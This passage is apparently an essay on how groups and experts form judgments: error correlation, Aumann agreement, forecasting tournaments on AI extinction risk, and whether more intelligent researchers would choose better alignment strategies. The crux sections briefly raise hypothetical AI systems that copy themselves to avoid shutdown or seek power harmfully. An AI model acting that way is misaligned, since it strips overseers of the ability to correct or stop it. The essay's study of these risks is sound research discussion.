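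Hong and Page assume that no single problem solver always finds the best solution, but that some type of solver can improve on any solution that falls short of the best. A large enough random group will contain every type, so it will always reach the best solution. If the crowd to choose from is also large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, so the random group will do better than they do because they will sometimes miss the best solution.

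The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee the result. The random group does better because it contains everyone useful, including the best solver, while the "high-ability" group is in effect one person. She is right that the theorem is no evidence about real teams. It assumes that the best solvers get stuck in the same places, and whether that is true of a company's ten best engineers is an empirical question.

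The model also leaves out the task of recognizing the better solution, for which groups need ability. Its problem solvers always agree on which of two solutions is better, so when Bob finds an improvement, Ann accepts it. In a dispute about strategy, a member may have the best idea but fail to convince anyone. Still, the example shows that a second person with the same blind spots adds nothing, however able both are.

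### Adding ability or adding independence

Ability helps most when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. On the bat-and-ball questions in Blanchard and colleagues' study, individuals got 48 percent right and pairs got 70 percent. If two people each independently have a 48 percent chance of being right, at least one of them will be right about 73 percent of the time. The pairs came close to that, perhaps because anyone who sees why the ball costs 5 cents can explain it in a sentence. Answering each question a second time may also have helped. For problems like this, a group should recruit the people most likely to find the answer.

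Independence matters more when nobody can demonstrate the answer and the group has to combine opinions. Suppose that each member's errors average zero and have an expected squared size of *s*, and that any two members' errors correlate at *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has an expected squared error of

*s* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

The second part shrinks as the group grows, but the first does not, because averaging can't remove errors that the members share. The formula gives these results for groups of five:

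| | *s* | *r* | Group's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 100 | .5 | 60 |
| More able members | 80 | .5 | 48 |
| More independent members | 100 | .2 | 36 |
| More able members who think more alike | 80 | .7 | 61 |

More able members always help a group if nothing else changes. But if the group recruits them from the same few departments, or from among people who share a theory, their errors may be more similar. In the last row, this similarity cancels the whole gain from their ability. Expanding the original group from five people to twenty would reduce its expected error only from 60 to 52.5.

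A group can make its members' estimates somewhat more independent, without changing who is in it, by having everyone write down an estimate and their reasons before the discussion. If the most confident person speaks first, the others may adopt that person's error. Discussion is still useful afterward. People are better at finding flaws in arguments they think are someone else's, and in the forecasting tournament, randomly assigned teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

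However, independent errors make up for lower accuracy only up to a point. Suppose an expert's expected squared error is 100. Averaging her estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague, whose errors correlate with hers at .9, reduces the error to 95. Averaging it instead with that of a much weaker judge, whose expected squared error is 250 but whose errors are uncorrelated with hers, reduces it to 87.5. If the weaker judge's expected squared error is 400, averaging raises the error to 125.

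## Why highly able experts go on disagreeing

Many experts still disagree after years of hearing each other's arguments, which should presumably have brought their views closer together. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated and doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. All three know the field as well as anyone, so a lack of ability or knowledge can't easily explain their disagreement.

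### How wrong a divided group must be

Suppose half the members of a group give an event a 5 percent chance and the other half give it 35 percent. If the correct probability, given the evidence, is *p* percent and lies between those figures, half the group is off by *p* − 5 points and the other half by 35 − *p* points. Their average error is

((*p* − 5) + (35 − *p*)) / 2 = 15 points.

If *p* lies outside the range, the average error is larger. So we know the members are off by at least 15 points on average, even without knowing who is wrong.

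When experts disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can also all agree and be wrong. If everyone says 5 percent, the minimum error implied by the spread of their estimates is zero, but the whole group could still be off by 30 points.

The calculation assumes that the evidence supports a single correct probability, which some philosophers deny. If people can reasonably start from different assumptions, both halves of the group might be reasoning well.

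### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people have the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

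To see why, let *M* be everything that is still possible given their common knowledge. The different pieces of private information Nora might have received divide *M* into separate parts. Her probability for the event must be the same number, *x*, in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given *M* is an average over the parts, so it is also *x*. By the same reasoning, it equals Sam's probability, *y*. Because they share the same prior beliefs, the event has only one probability given *M*, so *x* = *y*.

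In a simple case, people can reach this agreement just by exchanging probabilities. Suppose Nora and Sam both start by giving a theory a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Nora sees a result that is twice as likely if the theory is true, so her odds become 2 to 1 (67 percent). Sam sees an independent result that is four times as likely if the theory is false, so his become 1 to 4 (20 percent). When they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds are 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, so both should give the theory a 33 percent chance.

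Experts who start from different beliefs can still disagree after sharing their evidence. Suppose Nora thinks a theory is 80 percent likely to be true, and Sam thinks it is 20 percent likely. They then see the same two results, which together count against the theory by 2 to 1. Nora ends up at 67 percent and Sam at 11, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Only much stronger evidence would bring them close to agreement. If a further experiment favored the theory by 2,000 to 1, both would be more than 99 percent sure it was true.

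*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical priors as especially problematic when people apply Aumann's agreement theorem to real disputes. Making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge can also be difficult. Able people who openly go on disagreeing may have started from different beliefs, reasoned badly, or doubted that the other side was reasoning well. Higher intelligence could reduce reasoning errors, but it doesn't give people the same starting beliefs.

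### Should people move toward an equally able opponent?

The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that people should become less confident when someone equally able and well informed disagrees with them. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out each share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45.

Suppose each friend is right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that only the first friend is right is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent, and the chance that only the second is right is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent. If their answers differ, each should lower their confidence from 95 percent to just under 50 percent.

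Thomas Kelly objects that the disagreement is only part of the evidence. If two friends get different totals for a bill and one of them added correctly, the figures on the bill still support that friend's answer. Someone who has judged the evidence correctly may therefore be entitled to keep their view. But people who have made a mistake usually feel just as sure that they are right, so Kelly's argument gives them little practical help in deciding whether to change their minds.

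The friends know from many past bills that they are equally reliable, but people who disagree about AI have no similar record to compare. Elga points out that opponents on a complicated issue tend to disagree about many related questions too, so each side, judging by its own views, has some reason to think the other a worse judge of the subject. Elga may be right, but people can also easily use this reasoning as an excuse to dismiss any opponent.

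### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, tested whether able people with opposing views could persuade each other. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, explained their forecasts and discussed them in teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the median superforecaster. They disagreed most about AI, which specialists gave a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organizers offered bonuses for explaining a forecast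 persuasively and for predicting what other participants would say.

Few participants in the study reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) changed their minds. The researchers find this puzzling if people were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they note that participants who believed strongly in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

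This fits the view that people mostly use reasoning to defend what they believe, but different starting assumptions would explain the extreme long-range forecasts just as well. Two people can agree on how fast AI will improve over the next two years but disagree about what it will do once it is far more capable than humans. Their forecasts will then differ only at long range, even if neither person is trying to avoid embarrassment.

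The format may also have made persuasion difficult. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of hasty notes and slow written exchanges, and one recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback. A commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the specialists and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out.

Neither group's median necessarily represents its field. About 42 percent of the specialists and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters and specialists are probably less sensitive to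 the format, but nobody had tested this.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, on a single topic, with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

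Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small drop in the concerned group's estimates is weak evidence of persuasion. Six of them lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

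Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. This outcome isn't very unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent that nobody had, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

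A reader who follows the philosophical advice to meet in the middle, giving both sides equal weight, still has to choose how to average their estimates. The ordinary average of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is about 10 percent. But if we convert the two estimates to odds and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), the result is only 1.7 percent. Raising the lower estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent would barely change the ordinary average, but it would roughly triple the geometric mean.

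### What would change their minds?

The researchers asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, preferably ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If no such ability appeared after years of further progress, the concerned participants would worry less.

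But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the skeptics were more interested in whether people would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would try to gain power in harmful ways.

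A general difficulty with cruxes is that if both sides agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect the outcome to bring them closer on average. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, and both think there is an even chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, the concerned person's estimate will rise to 30 percent and the skeptic's to 1.8 percent. If it doesn't, their estimates will fall to 10 and 0.2 percent. The gap will be either 28.2 or 9.8 percentage points, which averages 19, the same as now.

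A crux can narrow the gap between two sides on average only if they already disagree about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues note that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI progress while disagreeing about extinction. They therefore had few disagreements that the next several years could settle.

Another informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This may be because people conform to their friends, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that surprising new information had appeared.

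### Evidence, assumptions, definitions and values

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral categories. Similar categories help explain what the participants in the 2023 project disagreed about and why some disagreements last longer than others.

People who disagree because they have seen different evidence can share it or collect more, but how well this works depends on the subject. Physicists agree on what quantum mechanics predicts but not on what it says about reality, partly because several popular interpretations predict the same experimental results. Economists can measure what happened to jobs after a rise in the minimum wage, but they argue about what would have happened without it. Philosophers who know all the same arguments about free will still disagree,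 and no experiment is likely to settle the matter. All of these fields have very able people, so how much they agree probably depends more on the available evidence than on their intelligence.

The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both patterns are real, and the two groups disagree about which one AI resembles.

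The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A moderate difference in trust can have a large effect because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. If a conclusion requires five steps, someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, will give the conclusion a 59 percent chance, while someone who gives each step 70 percent will give it 17 percent.

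The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that skeptics and concerned participants were much closer when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy within the next thousand years. Timing seems to explain much of their disagreement, since the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the skeptics not until 2450.

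Because their values differ, people can also agree on a probability and disagree about what to do, or favor the same policy despite different probabilities. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of the skeptics wrote. Another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. For these participants, the differences in probability mattered less in practice than they appear to.

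### Agreement can be a shared error

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
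| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better, giving these outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 percent. But both groups gave each outcome less than a 50 percent chance, so a reader in 2022 who relied on their agreement would have been misled about AI progress.

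Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The median specialist expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events.

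The accuracy scores are also no guide to whose extinction forecasts to believe, because the most accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the least accurate. However, the test had only 38 questions, so it may be too unreliable a measure of accuracy to detect a modest relationship.

The organizers had hoped that skill at predicting other participants' forecasts might be an early sign of accuracy. People with this skill gave lower estimates of every risk. But the skill shows an understanding of other people's opinions, which is little help when most people make the same error, as they did about AI.

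The median forecast of many participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so their errors partly cancelled out. On the AI questions, though, the errors were mostly in the same direction.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who consults a single expert, however candid, will therefore see only about half of that variation.

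The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts expect it by 2050 and the superforecasters by 2047.

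These dates are easy to misread because they assume that the panel will reach agreement before 2100. If an expert thinks there is an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, that expert gives AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050. The definition of AGI is also demanding, so a person who uses the term for a weaker system could name a much earlier year without expecting faster progress.

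Unlike the opponents in the earlier projects, the panel's experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on at least one question. In 2025 and again in 2026, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap roughly in half. Nine months of news about AI may have changed their forecasts more than argument did, but the question was about AI's importance, not whether it will kill everyone.

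The panel also predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The three groups had made nearly the same forecast despite their very different knowledge, and that forecast already looked too low with more than seven months of the year left.

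## Would more intelligent researchers choose better alignment strategies?

Alignment researchers have to choose a strategy before anyone knows which will work. Some try to improve the methods developers already use to train AI, while others think AI smarter than people will require new theory. A few propose making researchers more intelligent, partly so that they would choose better strategies.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's claim

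Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement on the book's website, they write that alignment looks solvable. But they think a researcher's belief that a solution works is not good evidence that it does, because people are not intelligent enough to judge this reliably.

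Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of alchemists, who kept thinking they had learned how to turn lead into gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a mistake with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They want researchers who can find the right answer from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and stop being systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. Such people would still make mistakes, but might reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed."

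A hypothetical example shows why they set such a high standard. Suppose that 1 in 100 alignment plans would work, and that a researcher approves 90 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, she will approve 90 good ones and 1,980 bad ones, so a plan she approves has about a 4 percent chance of working. If she halves the rate at which she approves bad plans, the chance rises only to 8 percent. To reach 90 percent, she could approve only about 1 in 1,000 bad plans. Better plans would also help. If 5 in 100 would work, a plan she approves would have a 19 percent chance of working, even if her judgment didn't improve.

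The examples of Einstein and von Neumann are not very encouraging. Einstein spent about three decades on a unified theory of physics without success, and von Neumann was sure of a war that never came. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they mean people more intelligent than either man. Nobody has observed such a person, so their claim is a conjecture, and they word it as one. They also say that enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and that companies would have to stop developing more powerful AI in the meantime.

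### The reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancing human intelligence, supports the proposal with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to check for status quo bias. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so he concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk, though he adds that this isn't really a proof.

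We can apply the reversal test to judgment too. Less intelligent researchers would presumably not choose better strategies, so anyone who thinks more intelligent researchers wouldn't either has to explain why the present level is the best. But the test can't rule out that the benefit levels off, so that lowering intelligence would make judgment worse and raising it would not improve it. Eyesight may work this way in proofreading. A proofreader with blurred vision misses errors, but one whose sight is twice as sharp as normal may catch no more than anyone else.

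Torres (2010), in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, argues that the power to cause extinctions and global catastrophes has grown with human intelligence. This is a fair challenge to the idea that more intelligence must make humanity safer. But much of that power comes from accumulated knowledge, and its growth is weak evidence about whether a more intelligent researcher would choose a better plan.

Benson-Tilsen himself describes another weakness in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects arguments against enhancement, including some he doesn't accept. Institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so society might be worse at noticing when much more intelligent people are mistaken or overconfident. That would be one reason why the present level of intelligence could be safer than a higher one.

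He has three other arguments about judgment. Judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so he expects greater intelligence to improve them. Some problems allow only one attempt, so people have to rely on theory and foresight instead of trial and error. Finally, he thinks self-deception is a matter of degree. People can easily talk themselves out of worrying about an abstract danger, but understanding a danger makes it concrete. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will fear a used needle, even though the virus is invisible.

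The argument about self-deception implies that the people who understand AI best should tend to agree about its dangers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree, so their level of understanding is evidently not enough to produce agreement. Benson-Tilsen's agreement with Yudkowsky is weaker support than it looks, because the first reason he gives for favoring enhancement is that Yudkowsky recommends it.

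### Wentworth's argument about hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of his colleagues work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter most. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

One of Wentworth's explanations is selection. He imagines a newcomer, Alice, who works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Another newcomer, Bob, works on having AI systems debate each other. He produces modest results, so he keeps his funding and stays. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth also thinks that many researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier.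 They then justify the easier work, and if someone refutes their justification, they find another.

As a remedy, he would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical skill of a physics postdoc. In his experience, such people often see a way into the hard problems, while typical science undergraduates do not. He also thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study, so his claim isn't purely about intelligence.

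One later reviewer of the essay found its description of researchers flinching from hard problems insightful. Another objected that much of what Wentworth criticizes is sensible prioritization, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in a well-known training program. The objection about priorities has some force, because a problem that is ten times as important is still the worse choice for a researcher who is thirty times less likely to solve it.

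Wentworth's remedy also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that able people often feel sure of ideas that will not work. If they are right, a physicist's sense of having found a workable approach is weak evidence of progress. Alchemists also thought they could see a way to make gold. Wentworth's own account also implies that more able recruits who made no progress would notice sooner than others and leave.

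### The case that wisdom does not follow

The opposing view is that researchers mainly lack wisdom, which higher intelligence would not supply. One argument against enhancement that Benson-Tilsen lists is that alignment may depend heavily on patience, humility and the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He thinks these traits are less closely related to IQ than technical problem-solving is. Enhancement might then do more for people who make AI more powerful than for people who try to make it safe. He compares this to a three-year-old gaining an adult's strength without an adult's self-control, which would be a disaster.

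Enhanced people might also become overconfident because they were more intelligent than everyone around them. If they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistakes and be less likely to catch them. Something similar can happen among unenhanced researchers. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher regrets having given an elaborate justification for working on decision theory in about 2016. The justification was true, but the researcher's main reason was that Yudkowsky worked on it.

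Critics also point to the behavior of very intelligent people today. A commenter on *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, a discussion of MIRI's early strategy, considers raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk "somewhat orthogonal", or largely unrelated, and thinks existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. Another commenter, on Benson-Tilsen's second essay, notes that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk.

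That observation is weak evidence of poor judgment, because some of these people may have thought about the risk and concluded that it is small, and others may prefer mathematics. Benson-Tilsen tentatively replies that good strategic judgment may require both high intelligence and other rare traits. If only one person in 1,000 had the other traits, whatever their IQ, 999 out of 1,000 geniuses would lack good strategic judgment, even if intelligence made a great difference to people who had the traits.

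More intelligent researchers might only be better at defending a mistaken plan. Perkins's studies of one-sided arguments make this plausible, but his subjects were students discussing public policy, and nobody has run a similar study with alignment researchers and their own plans.

### Four parts of choosing a strategy

Intelligence probably helps with some parts of choosing an alignment strategy but not others. A researcher deciding whether to spend five years on AI debate has to solve technical problems, compare debate with other research directions, estimate the chance that her plan will fail, and change course if it goes badly.

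Intelligence is most likely to help with technical problems whose answers people can check, such as whether a proof about debate as an alignment method is valid. Intelligence tests also consist of problems with checkable answers, and colleagues can catch mistakes in such work, as they did with Teller's first hydrogen bomb design.

Ranking research directions resembles forecasting, where intelligence helps modestly. A researcher can soon learn which of two methods scores better on a standard test, but she may not learn for many years, if ever, whether either would control an AI far more capable than today's. She therefore gets little of the feedback that people need to improve their judgment.

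Higher intelligence may not help a researcher estimate the chance that her own plan will fail. Most studies find that it does not reduce myside bias, and expertise did little to improve calibration in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. But the studies of myside bias mostly used social and political questions, so the result might differ for technical plans. In any case, she can ask someone with no stake in the plan to estimate its chances, which is much easier than enhancing anyone's intelligence.

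The evidence is mixed on whether more intelligent researchers would be more likely to change strategy. More intelligent participants in the forecasting tournament updated their forecasts more often, but their careers didn't depend on a particular answer. In Perkins's small study, the more intelligent students were less likely to change their minds.

MIRI's history shows that able people can spend years on a plan they later abandon. Its founders, including Yudkowsky, set it up in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003, but for years it still planned to build a safe superhuman AI itself. One participant in the discussion of that plan thinks Yudkowsky is often seriously wrong or overconfident about strategy. The same person puts him in at least the top 1 percent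 for willingness to change his mind, but thinks it is harmful that this can take him years. Another participant disputes that he is overconfident. The history of one organization can't show how intelligence affects such changes of course.

### Can researchers predict which ideas will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how well AI researchers compare ideas. The study used pairs of ideas from conference papers, where both ideas had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a majority of benchmarks (standard tests). Between them, 25 experts in language processing judged 45 difficult pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. About two thirds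 of the experts had published on their topic.

The majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may have had some skill. But they agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for five people tossing coins.

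Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. Together these five were right 60 percent of the time. This doesn't show that some experts are good at the task, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would be right about 69 percent of the time on average.

The researchers did not test the experts' intelligence, so the study can't show whether more intelligent researchers predict better. It does suggest that experience and publications are not enough to make people good at hard comparisons. Experts might do better on typical pairs, or on their own projects, which they know far better than a summary read in a few minutes. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled people. Future studies could test whether this happens less or more often to researchers with greater mathematical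 ability.

An AI system outperformed the experts, getting 64.4 percent right on the same pairs and 77 percent on a larger set of 1,585. The researchers had trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Without this training, its accuracy on the larger set was only about 52 percent, and o3, a model designed for reasoning, did about as badly. Learning from thousands of outcomes therefore mattered more than general reasoning ability, which fits the view that good judgment comes from practice and feedback. But the same training raised the accuracy of an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45 to 53.7 percent. The stronger model gained more from the same feedback, perhaps because it was more capable or because it knew more recent research. Language models learn very differently from people, so this is only weak evidence that more capable researchers would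 also gain more from feedback.

### How much might enhancement improve judgment?

The forecasting research allows a rough estimate. Imagine a rise in intelligence of three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling for editing genes in adult brains, and expects more from changing genes before birth. If the relationship between intelligence and judgment is causal and linear, the gain in judgment is the correlation times the gain in intelligence:

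0.32 × 3 = 0.96 standard deviations

0.10 × 3 = 0.30 standard deviations.

The correlation of 0.32 is the earlier illustrative estimate for forecasting accuracy, corrected for restriction of range. The 0.10 comes from the last 50 questions in the first two years of the tournament, when the forecasters had had a lot of practice. Enhancement would take someone with average judgment to about the 83rd percentile if the correlation is 0.32, and to the 62nd if it is 0.10. The smaller gain is about half of what forecasters got from working in a team.

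Both assumptions are doubtful. Part of the correlation may come from education, though measurement error makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Each additional standard deviation of intelligence may also help less than the one before. If each helps half as much, the higher estimate falls to 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.56.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the reverse. They think people past a certain level of intelligence become able to find and correct their own flaws, so judgment would improve faster than a straight line predicts. The data can't exclude this, because they include almost nobody near that level. But the claim depends on such an acceleration, because even the higher linear estimate describes a forecaster whom about one person in six would beat, not someone who succeeds whenever they expect to.

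### A test with scored predictions

Researchers could find out whether intelligence improves judgments about alignment research by having people predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Participants would first take a difficult intelligence test and a test of their knowledge of the field. They would then estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a new method for detecting deception in AI systems will beat an older one, and the organizers would calculate Brier scores for their predictions.

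Each researcher in such a study would need to judge many pairs of ideas. Suppose researchers' true accuracy at picking the better idea has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On nine pairs, the average number per expert in Wen and colleagues' study, luck adds a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the scores would have a reliability of only about .08. On 100 pairs, luck adds 5 points and the reliability rises to .50, but at nine minutes per pair, each researcher would need 15 hours. With 100 pairs each, a true correlation of .30 between intelligence and accuracy would appear as about .21, and the study would need about 175 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the true correlation were .10, the study would need almost 1,600 people.

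Published results could supply enough questions for practice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark rankings. Unpublished experiments would be better for the real test, because participants couldn't already know the answers, but they take a lot of work. Wen and colleagues also tested their AI system on a small set of unpublished ideas, which had taken expert researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out.

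Some of the questions should concern the participants' own projects. A colleague with the same information would also forecast each project's results, and the difference between the two forecasts would show how much people favor their own plans. To measure whether people change their minds, the organizers could release early results halfway through and compare each person's revision with the one that Bayes' rule requires. They could also show a random half of the participants their scores during the study, to see whether feedback helps more able people most.

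The most useful questions would be about whether a safety method that works on today's AI will still work on a more capable system a year later. Alignment researchers face a larger version of this problem when they choose a strategy for superhuman AI. Researchers who can't predict well one year ahead have little reason to be confident about AI far beyond human ability, though those who can could still be wrong about it.
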